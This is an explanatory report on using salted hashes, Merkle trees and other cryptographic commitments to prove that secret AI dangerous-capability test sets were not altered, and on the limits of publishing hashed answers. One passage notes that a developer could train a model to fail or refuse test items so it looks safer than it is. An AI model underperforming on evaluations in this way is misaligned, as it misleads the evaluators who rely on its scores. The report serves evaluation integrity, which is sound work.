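# Cryptographic commitments and timestamps for secret AI test sets

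## Why a secret test set needs proof of its date and contents

Developers, governments and research institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. They give a model a test set, which is a collection of items with scoring rules, and count how many items the model gets right. Each item is a question or task with its reference answer. Publishing some of these test sets would do harm or ruin them as tests. A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders check such a set later without reading it now. The holder of the set computes a short value from the file, publishes that value, obtains outside evidence of the date, and runs the test. Months or years later, the holder shows the items to people who recompute the value and compare it with the published one. The computation takes a laptop well under a second, but a match proves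 less than people tend to assume.

### Harm and contamination

A good question about a dangerous subject can by itself reveal which step matters, and its reference answer supplies the solution. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, calls for tasks that could help an attacker, "while minimizing information hazards" (harms from the spread of true information). It also recommends tasks that correspond to the successive steps of a pathway to harm. This makes the hazards hard to minimize, because a test set that follows those steps closely is, with its answers attached, a rough guide to the pathway.

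Test designers therefore restrict who can read the items. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models give away dangerous biomedical information, keeps its unredacted high-risk prompts out of public repositories. Researchers who need them for an audit must state their purpose, their affiliation and how they will handle the data, and may receive only the smallest subset that serves the purpose. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists public and private chemical and biological tests in separate columns, and all the tests of high-risk capabilities are in the private one.

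Test sets are also kept secret to prevent contamination, which is a concern even when the questions are harmless. Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items during training, which inflates its score. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), it usually happens when developers scrape the repository that holds the test, scrape blog posts or teaching materials that discuss it, train on question-and-answer collections that resemble it, or deliberately add the items to the training data. Restricting downloads slows contamination but doesn't stop it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even access-controlled tests can reach a training corpus when people copy items into forums and derivative datasets.

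*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four openly available models for leaked test items. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted an item as leaked only if it was not in the model's input and the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. Some of that 16.6-point drop may not reflect inflated scores, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them before.

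How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of the same items and found almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.997. Those models are older ones, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and contamination had raised their scores by similar amounts. But an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities often cares less about rank than about whether one model crosses a threshold, and an inflated score can put a model on the wrong side of that threshold even if the rankings stay the same. A developer who has the items can also push the score too low by training a model to refuse or fail those questions, so that it looks safer than it is.

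### A test that the public cannot read

The US government now uses a classified test to help decide which AI models it asks to examine before release. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, directed national-security agencies to build "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, and their developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The administration finished the accompanying framework by August 1. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had not published the framework, benchmarks or thresholds, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

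The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It first received 132 pages, nearly all redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group that it was withholding 30 records in full, including a seven-page text of the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

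Although there are ordinary reasons to keep a hacking test secret, the arrangement has the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake.

### The parties and a running example

The discussion below involves four parties. The evaluator writes or holds the test set and makes the commitment. The developer is the company or group whose model the evaluator tests. An auditor is a person or body allowed to see some or all of the secret items to check claims about them. The public sees only what the other three publish.

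This report uses an invented example throughout. An institute, called the evaluator, holds 1,000 secret test items. It publishes a commitment to them in January, tests a developer's model on them in March, and opens the set to auditors the following year.

Suppose first that the institute skips the January step. In March the model answers 400 of the 1,000 items correctly, a score of 40%, and a score of 50% would require the developer to add safeguards. Someone at the institute who has seen the answers could delete 200 items that the model got wrong, which would raise the score to 400 out of 800, or 50%. Deleting 200 items that the model got right would lower it to 200 out of 800, or 25%. Every remaining item is genuine, so an auditor who reads all 800 a year later would find nothing wrong. Adding or rewording items would also work, and rewording is harder to spot.

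Evaluators can bias a score without meaning to. They do find ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers after a run, and they are right to fix them. But people tend to look for faults where a result surprises them, so even honest corrections can move the score toward what someone expected.

The developer might complain that the institute swapped in harder items after an earlier model did too well. The complaint may be true, or the developer may just dislike its score. The institute can produce its current file, but anyone can alter the date stored with a file, and the developer already disputes the institute's word. Without a record that somebody else can check, even an honest institute has no good way to show that it didn't change the test.

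*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says private tests "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone controls access, updates and scoring. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) warns that a firm that builds and runs a test may shape it to favour clients of its consulting business.

The simplest remedy is to publish the test. Anyone can rerun a public test, find its errors and dispute its scoring, and public tests have given researchers shared goals. Jake Taylor, who established the US government's AI testing body and now heads the company Axiomatic AI, wants that body to publish a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified process. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that cryptographers settled decades ago the objection that publication shows an adversary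 what to evade: the algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust the standards because experts examined them in the open. Secrecy can also favour insiders. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers largely missed the preview of the US framework that big companies received. Secrecy need not last if the content is harmless. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran its third batch of ten problems in early October and published the problems, solutions, referee reports and system logs on October 14.

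Taylor's comparison with cryptography works better for a test's methods than for its items. A cipher stays secure when its algorithm is published because its users still keep a key secret, and the items of a weapons test are more like the key. Truong and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They would publish a test's design, meaning what it measures and the evidence that it does so, but keep its content private, including the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching responses to the answer keys and the method of adding up the score. This is sensible, but it keeps hidden everything that the institute could have altered in March.

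### What a hash is

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file; any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used public method for computing one, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", without the quotation marks or a full stop. Its hash is:

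`d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592`

Change the "d" of "dog" to a "c", so that the fox jumps over a lazy cog, and the hash becomes:

`e4c4d8f3bf76b692de791a173e05321150f7a345b46484fe427f6acc7ecc81be`

The two strings agree in 5 of their 64 positions, about as often as two random strings would. Anyone can repeat the calculation with free software and will get the same characters if the text is identical, including the spaces.

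The institute can do the same with the file that holds its 1,000 items. If it publishes the hash in January and deletes 200 items in March, the shorter file will have a different hash, and the auditors will see the mismatch. But they can't tell from the hash whether a change was a corrected comma or a rewritten question, so an institute that repairs faulty items should keep the original file and explain each repair separately.

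Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a commitment based on the hash is binding. The only known general way to recover a file from its hash is to guess the contents and check each guess. Short or predictable items are vulnerable to guessing, so a proper commitment mixes in a long random secret called a salt.

The NSA could use the same method by publishing a salted hash of its hacking benchmark before the first company's model arrived. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents to the public. A year later, an inspector with the right clearance could check the file on the agency's computers against the hash to confirm that it had not changed.

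### Six claims that need separate evidence

When an evaluator announces that it "locked" its test set in advance, people may take this to mean several things, even if only one of them is true.

| Claim | How it could be false | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The set existed by January | The institute wrote it in April and backdated the file | A timestamp, meaning evidence from outside the institute that the hash existed by then |
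| The set has not changed | Someone reworded 40 items after the test | A match between the published hash and the file that the auditors receive |
| The institute used this set in March | It committed to one file and ran another | Records that tie the run to the committed file, perhaps from a secure enclave (hardware that signs a statement of which software it is running) |
| The model had not seen the items | A copy reached the training data in February | Evidence about who had access and what the developer trained on |
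| The institute prepared no other set | It committed to five sets and later showed the one with the most convenient score | A complete record of the institute's commitments |
| The items are good | Many of the reference answers are wrong | Expert review of the items |

A timestamped hash deals with only the first two rows, so Wohnig and colleagues combine several mechanisms in PeerBench, their proposed testing scheme. Test contributors publish hashes of their questions and answers beforehand and later reveal a random portion for checking. The scheme also runs models in a sealed environment, replaces some of the questions every round, and has reviewers judge the quality of items.

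The row about exposure conflicts with the row about dates, because a set that the institute fixed three years ago has had three years in which to leak. The set may also leak during the test. When an evaluator queries a model on the developer's own servers, every question is sent there in full, and Truong and colleagues point out that the developer may log it. Looking for signs of memorisation afterwards can miss a leak. Xiao and Cheng analysed results released by other researchers, who had deliberately trained some models on paraphrased test items. Their main check, which compares scores on the original and the paraphrased wording, caught none of those models. They found the leak only by adding a third set of newly written items.

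A hash also cannot show how good a test is. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found it unclear what subtasks the test contained and whether, for example, some only required retrieving facts. A hash would have fixed the exact text of the questions without telling readers what they tested. To address this, the paper recommends publishing an example question with a sample answer, redacted where safety requires it.

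## How a cryptographic commitment fixes a test set without showing it

A commitment to a test set prevents others from reading it, which cryptographers call hiding, and prevents the evaluator from changing it later, which they call binding. The two properties rest on different assumptions, and a careless evaluator can lose one while keeping the other.

### Commit, open, verify

In January the institute takes its data m, picks a long random value r, and computes `c = Commit(m; r)`. It publishes c and keeps m and r secret. A year later, it opens the commitment by giving m and r to an auditor, who verifies the commitment by repeating the calculation and checking that the result equals c.

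A scheme is binding if nobody can feasibly find two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), that contain different data but give the same c. This must hold even for the institute, which chose every input and had as long as it liked to prepare. Formally, any algorithm that runs in a realistic time must have only a negligible chance of finding such a pair, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the hash and the random value get longer.

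Cryptographers usually define hiding through a game. A snooper writes two test sets and gives both to the institute. The institute tosses a coin to choose one, commits to it and shows her the commitment c. The scheme is hiding if her chance of guessing which set the institute chose is not noticeably better than one half. This is a stricter standard than keeping her from reading the file, because she already knows the file is one of two.

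No scheme can be both binding and hiding against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If only one file could have produced c, the opponent can find it by trying every file with every random value. If two files could have produced c, a dishonest institute with the same power can find them both. So at least one of the two properties must depend on what computers cannot do in practice.

The committer must also commit before learning anything that would make a different choice more convenient. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which a company commits to an AI model so that an auditor can check its accuracy or fairness without seeing inside it. If the company sees the audit data first, it can prepare a model for that data and commit to it. One such model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but got only about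 30% on new samples from the same source. Of the nine published audit schemes reviewed in the paper, six were at least partly open to this. The commitments in those schemes worked as designed, but the company made them too late. The institute in the running example commits two months before it has any results.

### The salted hash

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use the standard construction in NoCherry, their protocol for auditing private datasets such as secret test sets. For each item they compute:

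`c = SHA-256(tag, salt, item hash)`

The item hash is the SHA-256 hash of the item's bytes. The salt is 32 random bytes, newly generated for each item. The tag is a fixed public label for the kind of object, which stops anyone from passing off a hash made for one purpose as one made for another.

Binding depends on collision resistance, the assumption that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. If the institute could open c to two different items, either the items would have the same item hash or two different inputs to the outer calculation would give the same c. Either way, the institute would have found a collision in SHA-256.

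Collision resistance alone does not guarantee hiding. For example, a function that outputs a file's SHA-256 hash followed by the file's first sentence is as collision-resistant as SHA-256, but it reveals that sentence. For hiding, Karamuk and colleagues therefore assume that the salt is secret and unpredictable, and they model SHA-256 as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. No real hash function is a random oracle, but nobody has published a way to use the difference to read a salted item.

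The salt prevents people from checking guesses against a published hash. Suppose the institute published unsalted hashes of its 1,000 items, and someone at the developer suspected that one item came from a published exam. She could type the question and answer in the institute's format, compute the hash and look for it in the list. A match would confirm her guess, and the developer could train its model on that item. Her text would have to match exactly, so long questions with unusual wording would be fairly safe. But a program can try millions of variants, which is enough for questions built from a template, and short answers hashed on their own are even easier to guess. If the institute instead published one unsalted hash of the whole file, nobody would guess all 1,000 items at once, but someone who had bought a leaked copy could use the hash to confirm that it was genuine.

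With a salt, a guesser has to guess both the item and the salt at once. A 32-byte salt has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A machine testing a billion billion values per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

Each item needs its own salt, because opening an item reveals its salt. If all 1,000 items shared one salt, the first opening would let the auditors test guesses about the other 999. The institute doesn't have to store 1,000 salts, because the NoCherry software derives them all from one secret. If the derivation is one-way, a revealed salt doesn't help anyone find the others. If the institute loses the secret, it can still show auditors the original file, but it can no longer prove that the file matches the commitment.

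Pedersen commitments, which Torben Pedersen introduced in 1991, hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. The institute commits to a number m by publishing `C = g^m · h^r`, where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group of large prime order q and r is a secret random number. For any other number m′, exactly one r′ gives the same C, so the published value fits every possible m equally well.

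Binding is then the property that depends on limited computing power. Anyone with two openings of the same C can calculate `x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r)` modulo q, the exponent for which h = g^x. Finding x is the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers in a well-chosen group. Conversely, anyone who knows x can open C to any number, so the institute must not be free to pick h. It can instead derive h from a public text by a fixed procedure.

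A test set is much larger than one such number, so the institute would commit to the file's hash, and binding would then also depend on collision resistance. The extra work may be justified when items will stay dangerous for decades, because hiding has to last that long, while binding matters only until the auditors have finished. A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, but old Pedersen commitments would still hide their contents. For most evaluators a salted hash is the better choice, because auditors can check it with standard software and nobody knows a practical way to learn the file's contents from the hash while its 32-byte salt is secret.

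### Turning 1,000 items into one value

The institute must first decide exactly which bytes to hash, because two files can look identical on screen and still differ. Windows and Linux mark the end of a line differently, and Unicode, the standard for representing text, can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. If a program changes either of these when it saves the file again, an honest institute would fail its own audit. A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one way to write each item. The NoCherry specification defines the encoding precisely enough that two independently written programs produce the same bytes.

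The encoding must also mark where each field ends. Take the prompt "Continue the sequence 2, 3, 5," with the reference answer "7, 11". If the institute joins the two with a space, it gets the same text as from the prompt "Continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7," with the answer "11". It could then replace the harder item with the easier one without changing a byte or finding a hash collision. Writing the length of each field in front of it prevents this. The institute can publish the encoding rules in January, since they contain nothing secret.

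Next the institute computes a salted commitment for each of the 1,000 items and combines them in a Merkle tree. The commitments are the tree's leaves. The institute hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, remains. A tree with ten levels of hashing has room for 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, so 24 places are unused. The institute publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes long.

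Suppose that an auditor later wants to check item 437. The institute hands over the item, its salt and ten hashes:

1. The auditor computes the commitment to item 437 from the item and its salt.
2. She hashes it together with the commitment to item 438, which is the first of the ten values.
3. She combines the result with the second value, which covers items 439 and 440, and then with the third, which covers items 433 to 436.
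4. She continues in this way, with each value covering twice as many leaves as the one before. The tenth covers the whole other half of the tree, from leaf 513 onwards.
5. She compares her final result with the root that the institute published in January.

Ten hashes of 32 bytes come to 320 bytes, and she sees no other item. The order in which she joins the values also fixes each item's position, so the institute can't present item 437 as item 12. The ten hashes include the commitment to item 438, so without a salt she could test guesses about that item.

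Small design errors can undo binding even when the hash function is sound. Some trees repeat the last value when a level has an odd number of values. A tree with 1,000 leaves does this at the level with 125 values, so a list of 1,000 items has the same root as a list of 1,008 in which the last eight appear twice. Filling the empty places with a fixed public value and committing to the number of items avoids the problem. Leaves and inner nodes also need different tags, or the institute could present an inner node as an item commitment.

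| Method | What the institute publishes | What it must show to prove one item |
|---|---|---|
| One salted hash of the whole file | 32 bytes | All 1,000 items and the salt |
| A list of item commitments, as in NoCherry | About 67,000 bytes | The item and its salt |
| A Merkle tree | 32 bytes | The item, its salt and 320 bytes of hashes |

One hash over the whole file is enough if the auditors will read everything, and it leaves the fewest details to get wrong. But a mismatch doesn't show which part of the file changed. If each of 1,000 items has its own commitment and one item changes, the other 999 still match, so the auditors know which one to ask about.

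A list is also workable at this size. Karamuk and colleagues measured about 67 bytes per item, and a laptop made 100,000 item commitments in 200 milliseconds. They leave a tree version to future work. For a million items, the list would take up 67 megabytes, while a proof from a tree would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

None of these methods shows that every commitment has an item behind it. The institute could place random bytes among the leaves, and they would look like any other commitment until somebody asked the institute to open them. Under NoCherry's rule, a requested item without a valid opening fails the audit, which removes the incentive to include random bytes.

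### What to put inside the commitment

A score depends on more than the questions, so if the institute commits only to the questions, it can still change the score without altering any of them. In the running example, the score is 40% against a threshold of 50%.

| Part | What the institute could do after March if it had left this part out |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the instructions around each question | Rerun the test with "answer only if you are certain" added, so that the model declines more questions |
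| Reference answers | Start accepting a wrong answer that the model gave often |
| Grader code, which compares responses with reference answers | Stop counting "0.50" as a match for "1/2" |
| Scoring rule | Count an item as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, instead of only the first |
| Exclusion rules | Drop the items that the model refused to answer |
| Pass threshold | Move the line from 50% to 40% |

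Exclusion rules are easy to overlook, because leaving out items for a stated reason sounds like routine data cleaning. Suppose that 200 of the model's 600 failures were refusals. Counting them as wrong answers keeps the score at 40%, while excluding them raises it to the threshold. Either rule is defensible, because a refusal may mean that the model is safe or that slightly different wording would have got an answer. The institute has to choose a rule in January, before it knows how each would affect the score.

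A list written in January will not include every faulty item, so the committed rule can set out a procedure instead. For example, it can require that two experts who have not seen the model's responses agree that an item is faulty, and that the institute report the score both with and without that item.

If the grading script sends responses to a company's AI model, committing to the script does not prevent the company from changing the model. The institute should commit to the exact prompt and settings. If it can, it should also use a model whose files it holds and commit to a hash of those files.

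The prompts and answers belong to the items. The shared instructions, grader code, scoring rule, exclusion rules and threshold can take five of the tree's 24 free leaves. A sixth can list what each leaf contains, including the number of items, and the fixed value fills the remaining 18. Because each leaf has its own salt, the institute can open the grader code to a software expert who isn't cleared to read the items. If a threshold or an exclusion rule would reveal nothing dangerous, publishing it in plain text is better than committing to it, because the developer can then object before the test rather than after it.

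### How a committer can prepare two openings

An outsider who wants to replace a committed file must find another file that matches its existing hash. The committer also chooses the original file, so it can look for any two files with the same hash. For an n-bit hash, trial and error finds such a pair after about 2^(n/2) attempts, compared with 2^n for matching an existing hash. Finding a pair takes about 2^128 attempts for SHA-256, which is far beyond any computer. For MD5, an older function with a 128-bit hash, it takes about 2^64, and known flaws make the work much smaller. The salt does not help, because the committer chooses that too.

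In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, published in November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger described twelve PDF files they had made that each named a different winner but had the same MD5 hash. The ten names they disclosed included Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. Higher up the same page, they had claimed that a Sony PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the winner, and had published the hash while keeping the prediction secret, supposedly so as not to influence voters.

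They used chosen-prefix collisions. The attacker writes two different beginnings, then computes extra data for each until the two files have the same hash. Eleven such collisions gave all twelve files the same hash, and the extra data was in an image object that a PDF viewer does not display. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and an ordinary four-core computer. Every file named only one candidate, and nobody could tell by reading one bit by bit that the other eleven existed.

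An institute that used MD5 could do the same with test sets. In December it could prepare twelve versions, ranging from easy to hard, that all have the same hash. It could publish that hash in January and, after the March test, show auditors the version with the most convenient score. The auditors would find a valid file whose hash matched the published one.

The election trick works only if the cheat prepared the right answer in advance. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) had already described a way around that limit. In its example, a man calling himself Nostradamus publishes a hash early in the year. After the year ends, he produces a document that matches the hash and begins with the exact closing prices of 500 stocks.

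The attack exploits the way MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 process a file, one 64-byte block at a time. Each block changes an intermediate value, and the value after the last block is the hash. Before committing, the attacker takes 2^k different intermediate values and searches for blocks that make them collide in pairs. He then makes the resulting values collide in pairs, and repeats this until all paths lead to one final value, which he publishes. Kelsey and Kohno call this a diamond structure. Later he writes whatever beginning he wants and searches for a block that links it to any of the 2^k stored values. He then adds the blocks he already found that lead from that value to the final one, so the complete file has the published hash.

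A wider diamond shortens the later search, to about 2^(n−k) attempts, but takes more work to build, about 2^(n/2+k/2+2). Kelsey and Kohno balanced the two and estimated the total work at 2^87 for MD5, 2^108 for SHA-1 and 2^172 for SHA-256. The SHA-256 figure is infeasible for any attacker and exceeds the 2^128 for a plain collision. But the attack would be the most useful one for a dishonest evaluator, who could delete the inconvenient items after seeing the results and still match the January hash.

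For SHA-256, the added blocks would total about 6,000 bytes. A strict text encoding leaves fewer places to hide them than a PDF does, and auditors should ask about any passage with no obvious purpose. These measures are only a partial defence because, as Kelsey and Kohno point out, the attacker has considerable control over the added text and can make it look ordinary.

SHA-1, designed in 1995, was also broken, though more slowly than MD5. Researchers described a theoretical collision attack in 2004 and carried one out in 2017 on a large cluster of graphics processors. In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* reported the first practical chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, the kind used in the election trick. An evaluator has no good reason to use either function, and an auditor should not treat a commitment based on either one as binding.

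### Attacks on SHA-256 in 2026

SHA-256 mixes each block of input in 64 steps. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer steps and measure progress by how many steps they can reach. No published attack produces a collision in the full function. The record for a collision attack stood at 31 steps from 2013 until 2026, when Zhang, Li and colleagues raised it to 37 with better automated search tools (*Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*).

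Attacks that people can carry out have also advanced. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended practical collisions from 31 steps to 35. In June, a follow-up preprint, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reduced the work for a 36-step collision to 2^58.1 operations, which is within reach of a well-funded group. It also gave the first attack on 38 steps, which takes 2^104.3 operations. That is about 14 million times fewer than trial and error needs, but still too many to run. The 39 steps in the title refer to SHA-512, a related function. On SHA-256 the method fails at 39 steps, so the best collision attack is still 26 steps short of the full function.

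An attack on hiding would need something closer to finding an input for a given hash, and attackers are further from being able to do that. Practical attacks of this kind reach about 20 steps of SHA-256, as shown in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026). Theoretical attacks reach 45 steps but would take more computation than anyone could carry out.

AI models have also begun to find attacks on cryptography, though so far none on SHA-256. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither affects any system in use. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026), who helped design the BLAKE family of hash functions, is confident that AI will not break established hash functions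 or ciphers. Aumasson argues that these functions and ciphers have no mathematical structure that a clever idea could exploit, and that people have already explored the known methods of attack very thoroughly.

The argument about structure has held up so far. In late November, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory weaken structured lattices, the mathematics behind many systems meant to withstand quantum computers, but running it would require a far better quantum computer than any that exists. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) calls hash functions less patterned than lattices and therefore more resistant to AI, though he runs a company whose products rely on hash functions. The argument about thorough searching looks weaker, because better search tools moved the SHA-256 record by seven steps in a few months after twelve years without progress.

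A future collision attack would do little damage to old commitments, because an institute can cheat with a collision only if it has both files ready before it publishes the hash. If somebody learns to make SHA-256 collisions in 2030, that won't help an institute that committed in January 2026. The institute would have to find a different file that matches the hash it already published, which is much harder. Researchers have been able to make MD5 collisions since 2004, but there is still no practical way to find a second file that matches an existing MD5 hash.

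An evaluator that wants a larger safety margin can build a second tree with SHA3-256, a standard function with a different internal design, and publish both roots. To cheat, the evaluator would then need two files that collide under both functions. The second tree should have its own salts, and the items stay hidden only as long as neither function leaks them. The second tree adds 32 published bytes and a fraction of a second of computing.

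## Publishing the questions and hiding only the answers

An evaluator can instead publish its questions and keep only the reference answers secret. The institute in the running example would release all 1,000 questions in January, each with a hash of its answer. Anyone with a model could ask it the questions, hash its responses and count the matches. Nobody would have to trust the institute's scoring or wait a year for auditors to see the questions.

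In this scheme, people grade a model by hashing its answers and comparing them with the published hashes, so the salt must be public rather than secret as it is with a hidden test set. Anyone trying to steal an answer can then run the same check as a grader. The hashes are still binding, but they are not hiding, since a person with two candidate answers can hash both and see which one matches.

### Hashmarking

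Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed this scheme for subjects such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. It has four steps:

1. Several experts each write questions and answers. They hash every answer with a deliberately slow hash function, using the question as the salt, and send the questions and hashes to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer those they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and hash and return their answers in the same way.
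3. The coordinator drops every question that too few experts answered, and every question on which the hashes disagree.
4. The coordinator publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

Bricman calls the coordinator an auditor, but its job is closer to the evaluator's. The coordinator never receives the answers in readable form, though it could try to guess them, as anyone could.

When experts working separately agree on an answer, that is some evidence that it is right, but they may have made the same mistake. Such mistakes are hard to find after publication, because an outsider sees only that a response failed to match. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians, then published the questions and withheld the answers. During testing, the contributors corrected four reference answers, three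 of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. They could do this because they could read both answers, whereas someone with only the hashes would have marked the model wrong on those three questions.

The answers must be, in Bricman's words, "obscure, yet unambiguous". They must be unambiguous because changing a single character changes the hash. Bricman suggests asking for the standard name of a chemical, or for its SMILES string, which writes a molecule's structure as text. SMILES strings need a further rule, because both CCO and OCC are valid for ethanol. The answers must be obscure because anyone can hash a list of candidates until one matches. It is hard to meet both requirements, because the easiest way to get experts to agree on a spelling is to ask for an entry in a standard list, and a guesser would start from the same list.

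### What a guess costs

An ordinary hash function is far too fast to hide the answers. *Does Argon2 Mean Your Password is Uncrackable?*, a July 2026 test by the password-security company Specops, used eight high-end graphics cards that together rent for about $5 an hour. They computed 221 billion SHA-256 hashes per second, enough to try ten million candidate answers in 45 microseconds.

Hashmarking borrows its defence from password storage. Argon2id, a slow hash function for passwords, fills a large block of memory and passes over it repeatedly. Graphics cards can do thousands of simple calculations at once, but this matters less when each calculation has to move a lot of data in and out of memory. The same eight cards managed only 490 Argon2id hashes per second. Bricman proposes much heavier settings than a website would use, with 100 mebibytes of memory and 128 passes, and puts the speed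 at about one hash per minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, trying every candidate for one question takes:

| Kind of answer | Candidates | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Multiple choice | 4 | 4 minutes |
| A shortlist from a capable model | 100 | 100 minutes |
| A number to two significant figures, somewhere within six powers of ten | 540 | 9 hours |
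| An entry in a list of 10,000 names | 10,000 | 7 days |
| An entry in a very large catalogue | 10 million | 19 years |

An attacker can spread nineteen core-years of work over many machines. A thousand cores would finish in a week and cost about $5,000, assuming a price of three cents per core-hour. Graphics cards might do better. *Minimum Password Settings*, a guide to choosing password-hashing parameters, gives a formula for the fastest possible attack based on a card's memory speed. With Bricman's settings and one consumer card from 2022, the formula gives at most 23 guesses per second, or ten million in about five days. Real cracking software may be much slower than this. In Specops' test, a single server processor made 730 guesses per second and beat all eight graphics cards.

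The public salt still helps a little. Each question is the salt for its own answer, so an attacker who wants all 1,000 answers has to hash the catalogue of possible answers separately for each question, rather than hashing it once and looking up every answer in the result.

A slower hash also slows down honest grading. At one minute per hash, grading one response to each of 1,000 questions takes about 17 core-hours. If the institute made the hash ten times slower, that grading would take about a week on one core, but someone guessing could still test a shortlist of 100 candidate answers to a question in about 17 hours. The maintainers of argon2-cffi, a software library for Argon2, warn that even a one-second hash won't protect a password on a public list of the 10,000 most common.

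### Guessing with a capable model

The work needed to find an answer depends on how many wrong candidates the attacker tries first, so anything that puts the right one near the top of the list weakens the scheme. Bricman recognized in 2023 that a language model could do this. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still produce the right answer once in 100 attempts, and the attacker can identify that attempt by checking each one against the hash.

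The Leipzig results suggest how much this helps. Stump and colleagues had asked contributors for "unguessable" answers, meaning that a reader who guessed several times without working out the answer would have no realistic chance of being right. They had three models attempt each of the 100 questions 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% of its attempts, but it got 44 questions right at least once, and on 19 of those it was right in at most three of the 20 attempts. Someone who had only those 20 attempts would often have had no good reason to pick the right one. If the contributors had published Bricman's slow hashes, and every answer had one fixed spelling, checking all of the model's answers would have taken less than 22 hours on one core and confirmed the right answer to 44 questions.

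Newer models need fewer attempts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the 100 questions in a single run with web search and code execution, and across all rounds only one question remains unsolved by any model. Contamination may explain some of these results, since the questions had been public since June. Models are also unusually strong at mathematics, so the figures don't carry over directly to biology or chemistry. But an evaluator can't withdraw a hash once people have copied it, so it has to choose questions that will still be too hard for models several years from now. The scheme protects an answer least when models are close to being able to find it, which is when an evaluator most wants to measure them.

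Bricman replies that the aim is only to make guessing hard enough that attackers look elsewhere, and that a model that finds the answer within a few attempts arguably had the knowledge already. The second point is fair as a claim about measurement, but it misses much of what an attacker gains. A person who can't tell which of 20 suggestions is correct may have to test them in a laboratory, and checking them against the hash can save that work. Bricman concedes that this confirmation would be valuable to bad actors.

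A public check that gives exact total scores, and that people can run as often as they like, will leak answers one at a time, even if it hides which answers are right. As Bricman points out, an attacker can change one answer, run the check again and see whether the total falls.

The same check could help someone train a model. Bricman argues that training would be difficult because each hash is slow to compute and gives no partial credit. That argument looks weaker now that developers routinely train models on problems with a right-or-wrong reward. The slow hash also stops being an obstacle after the first match, because the trainer then has the answer in plain text and can grade further attempts instantly.

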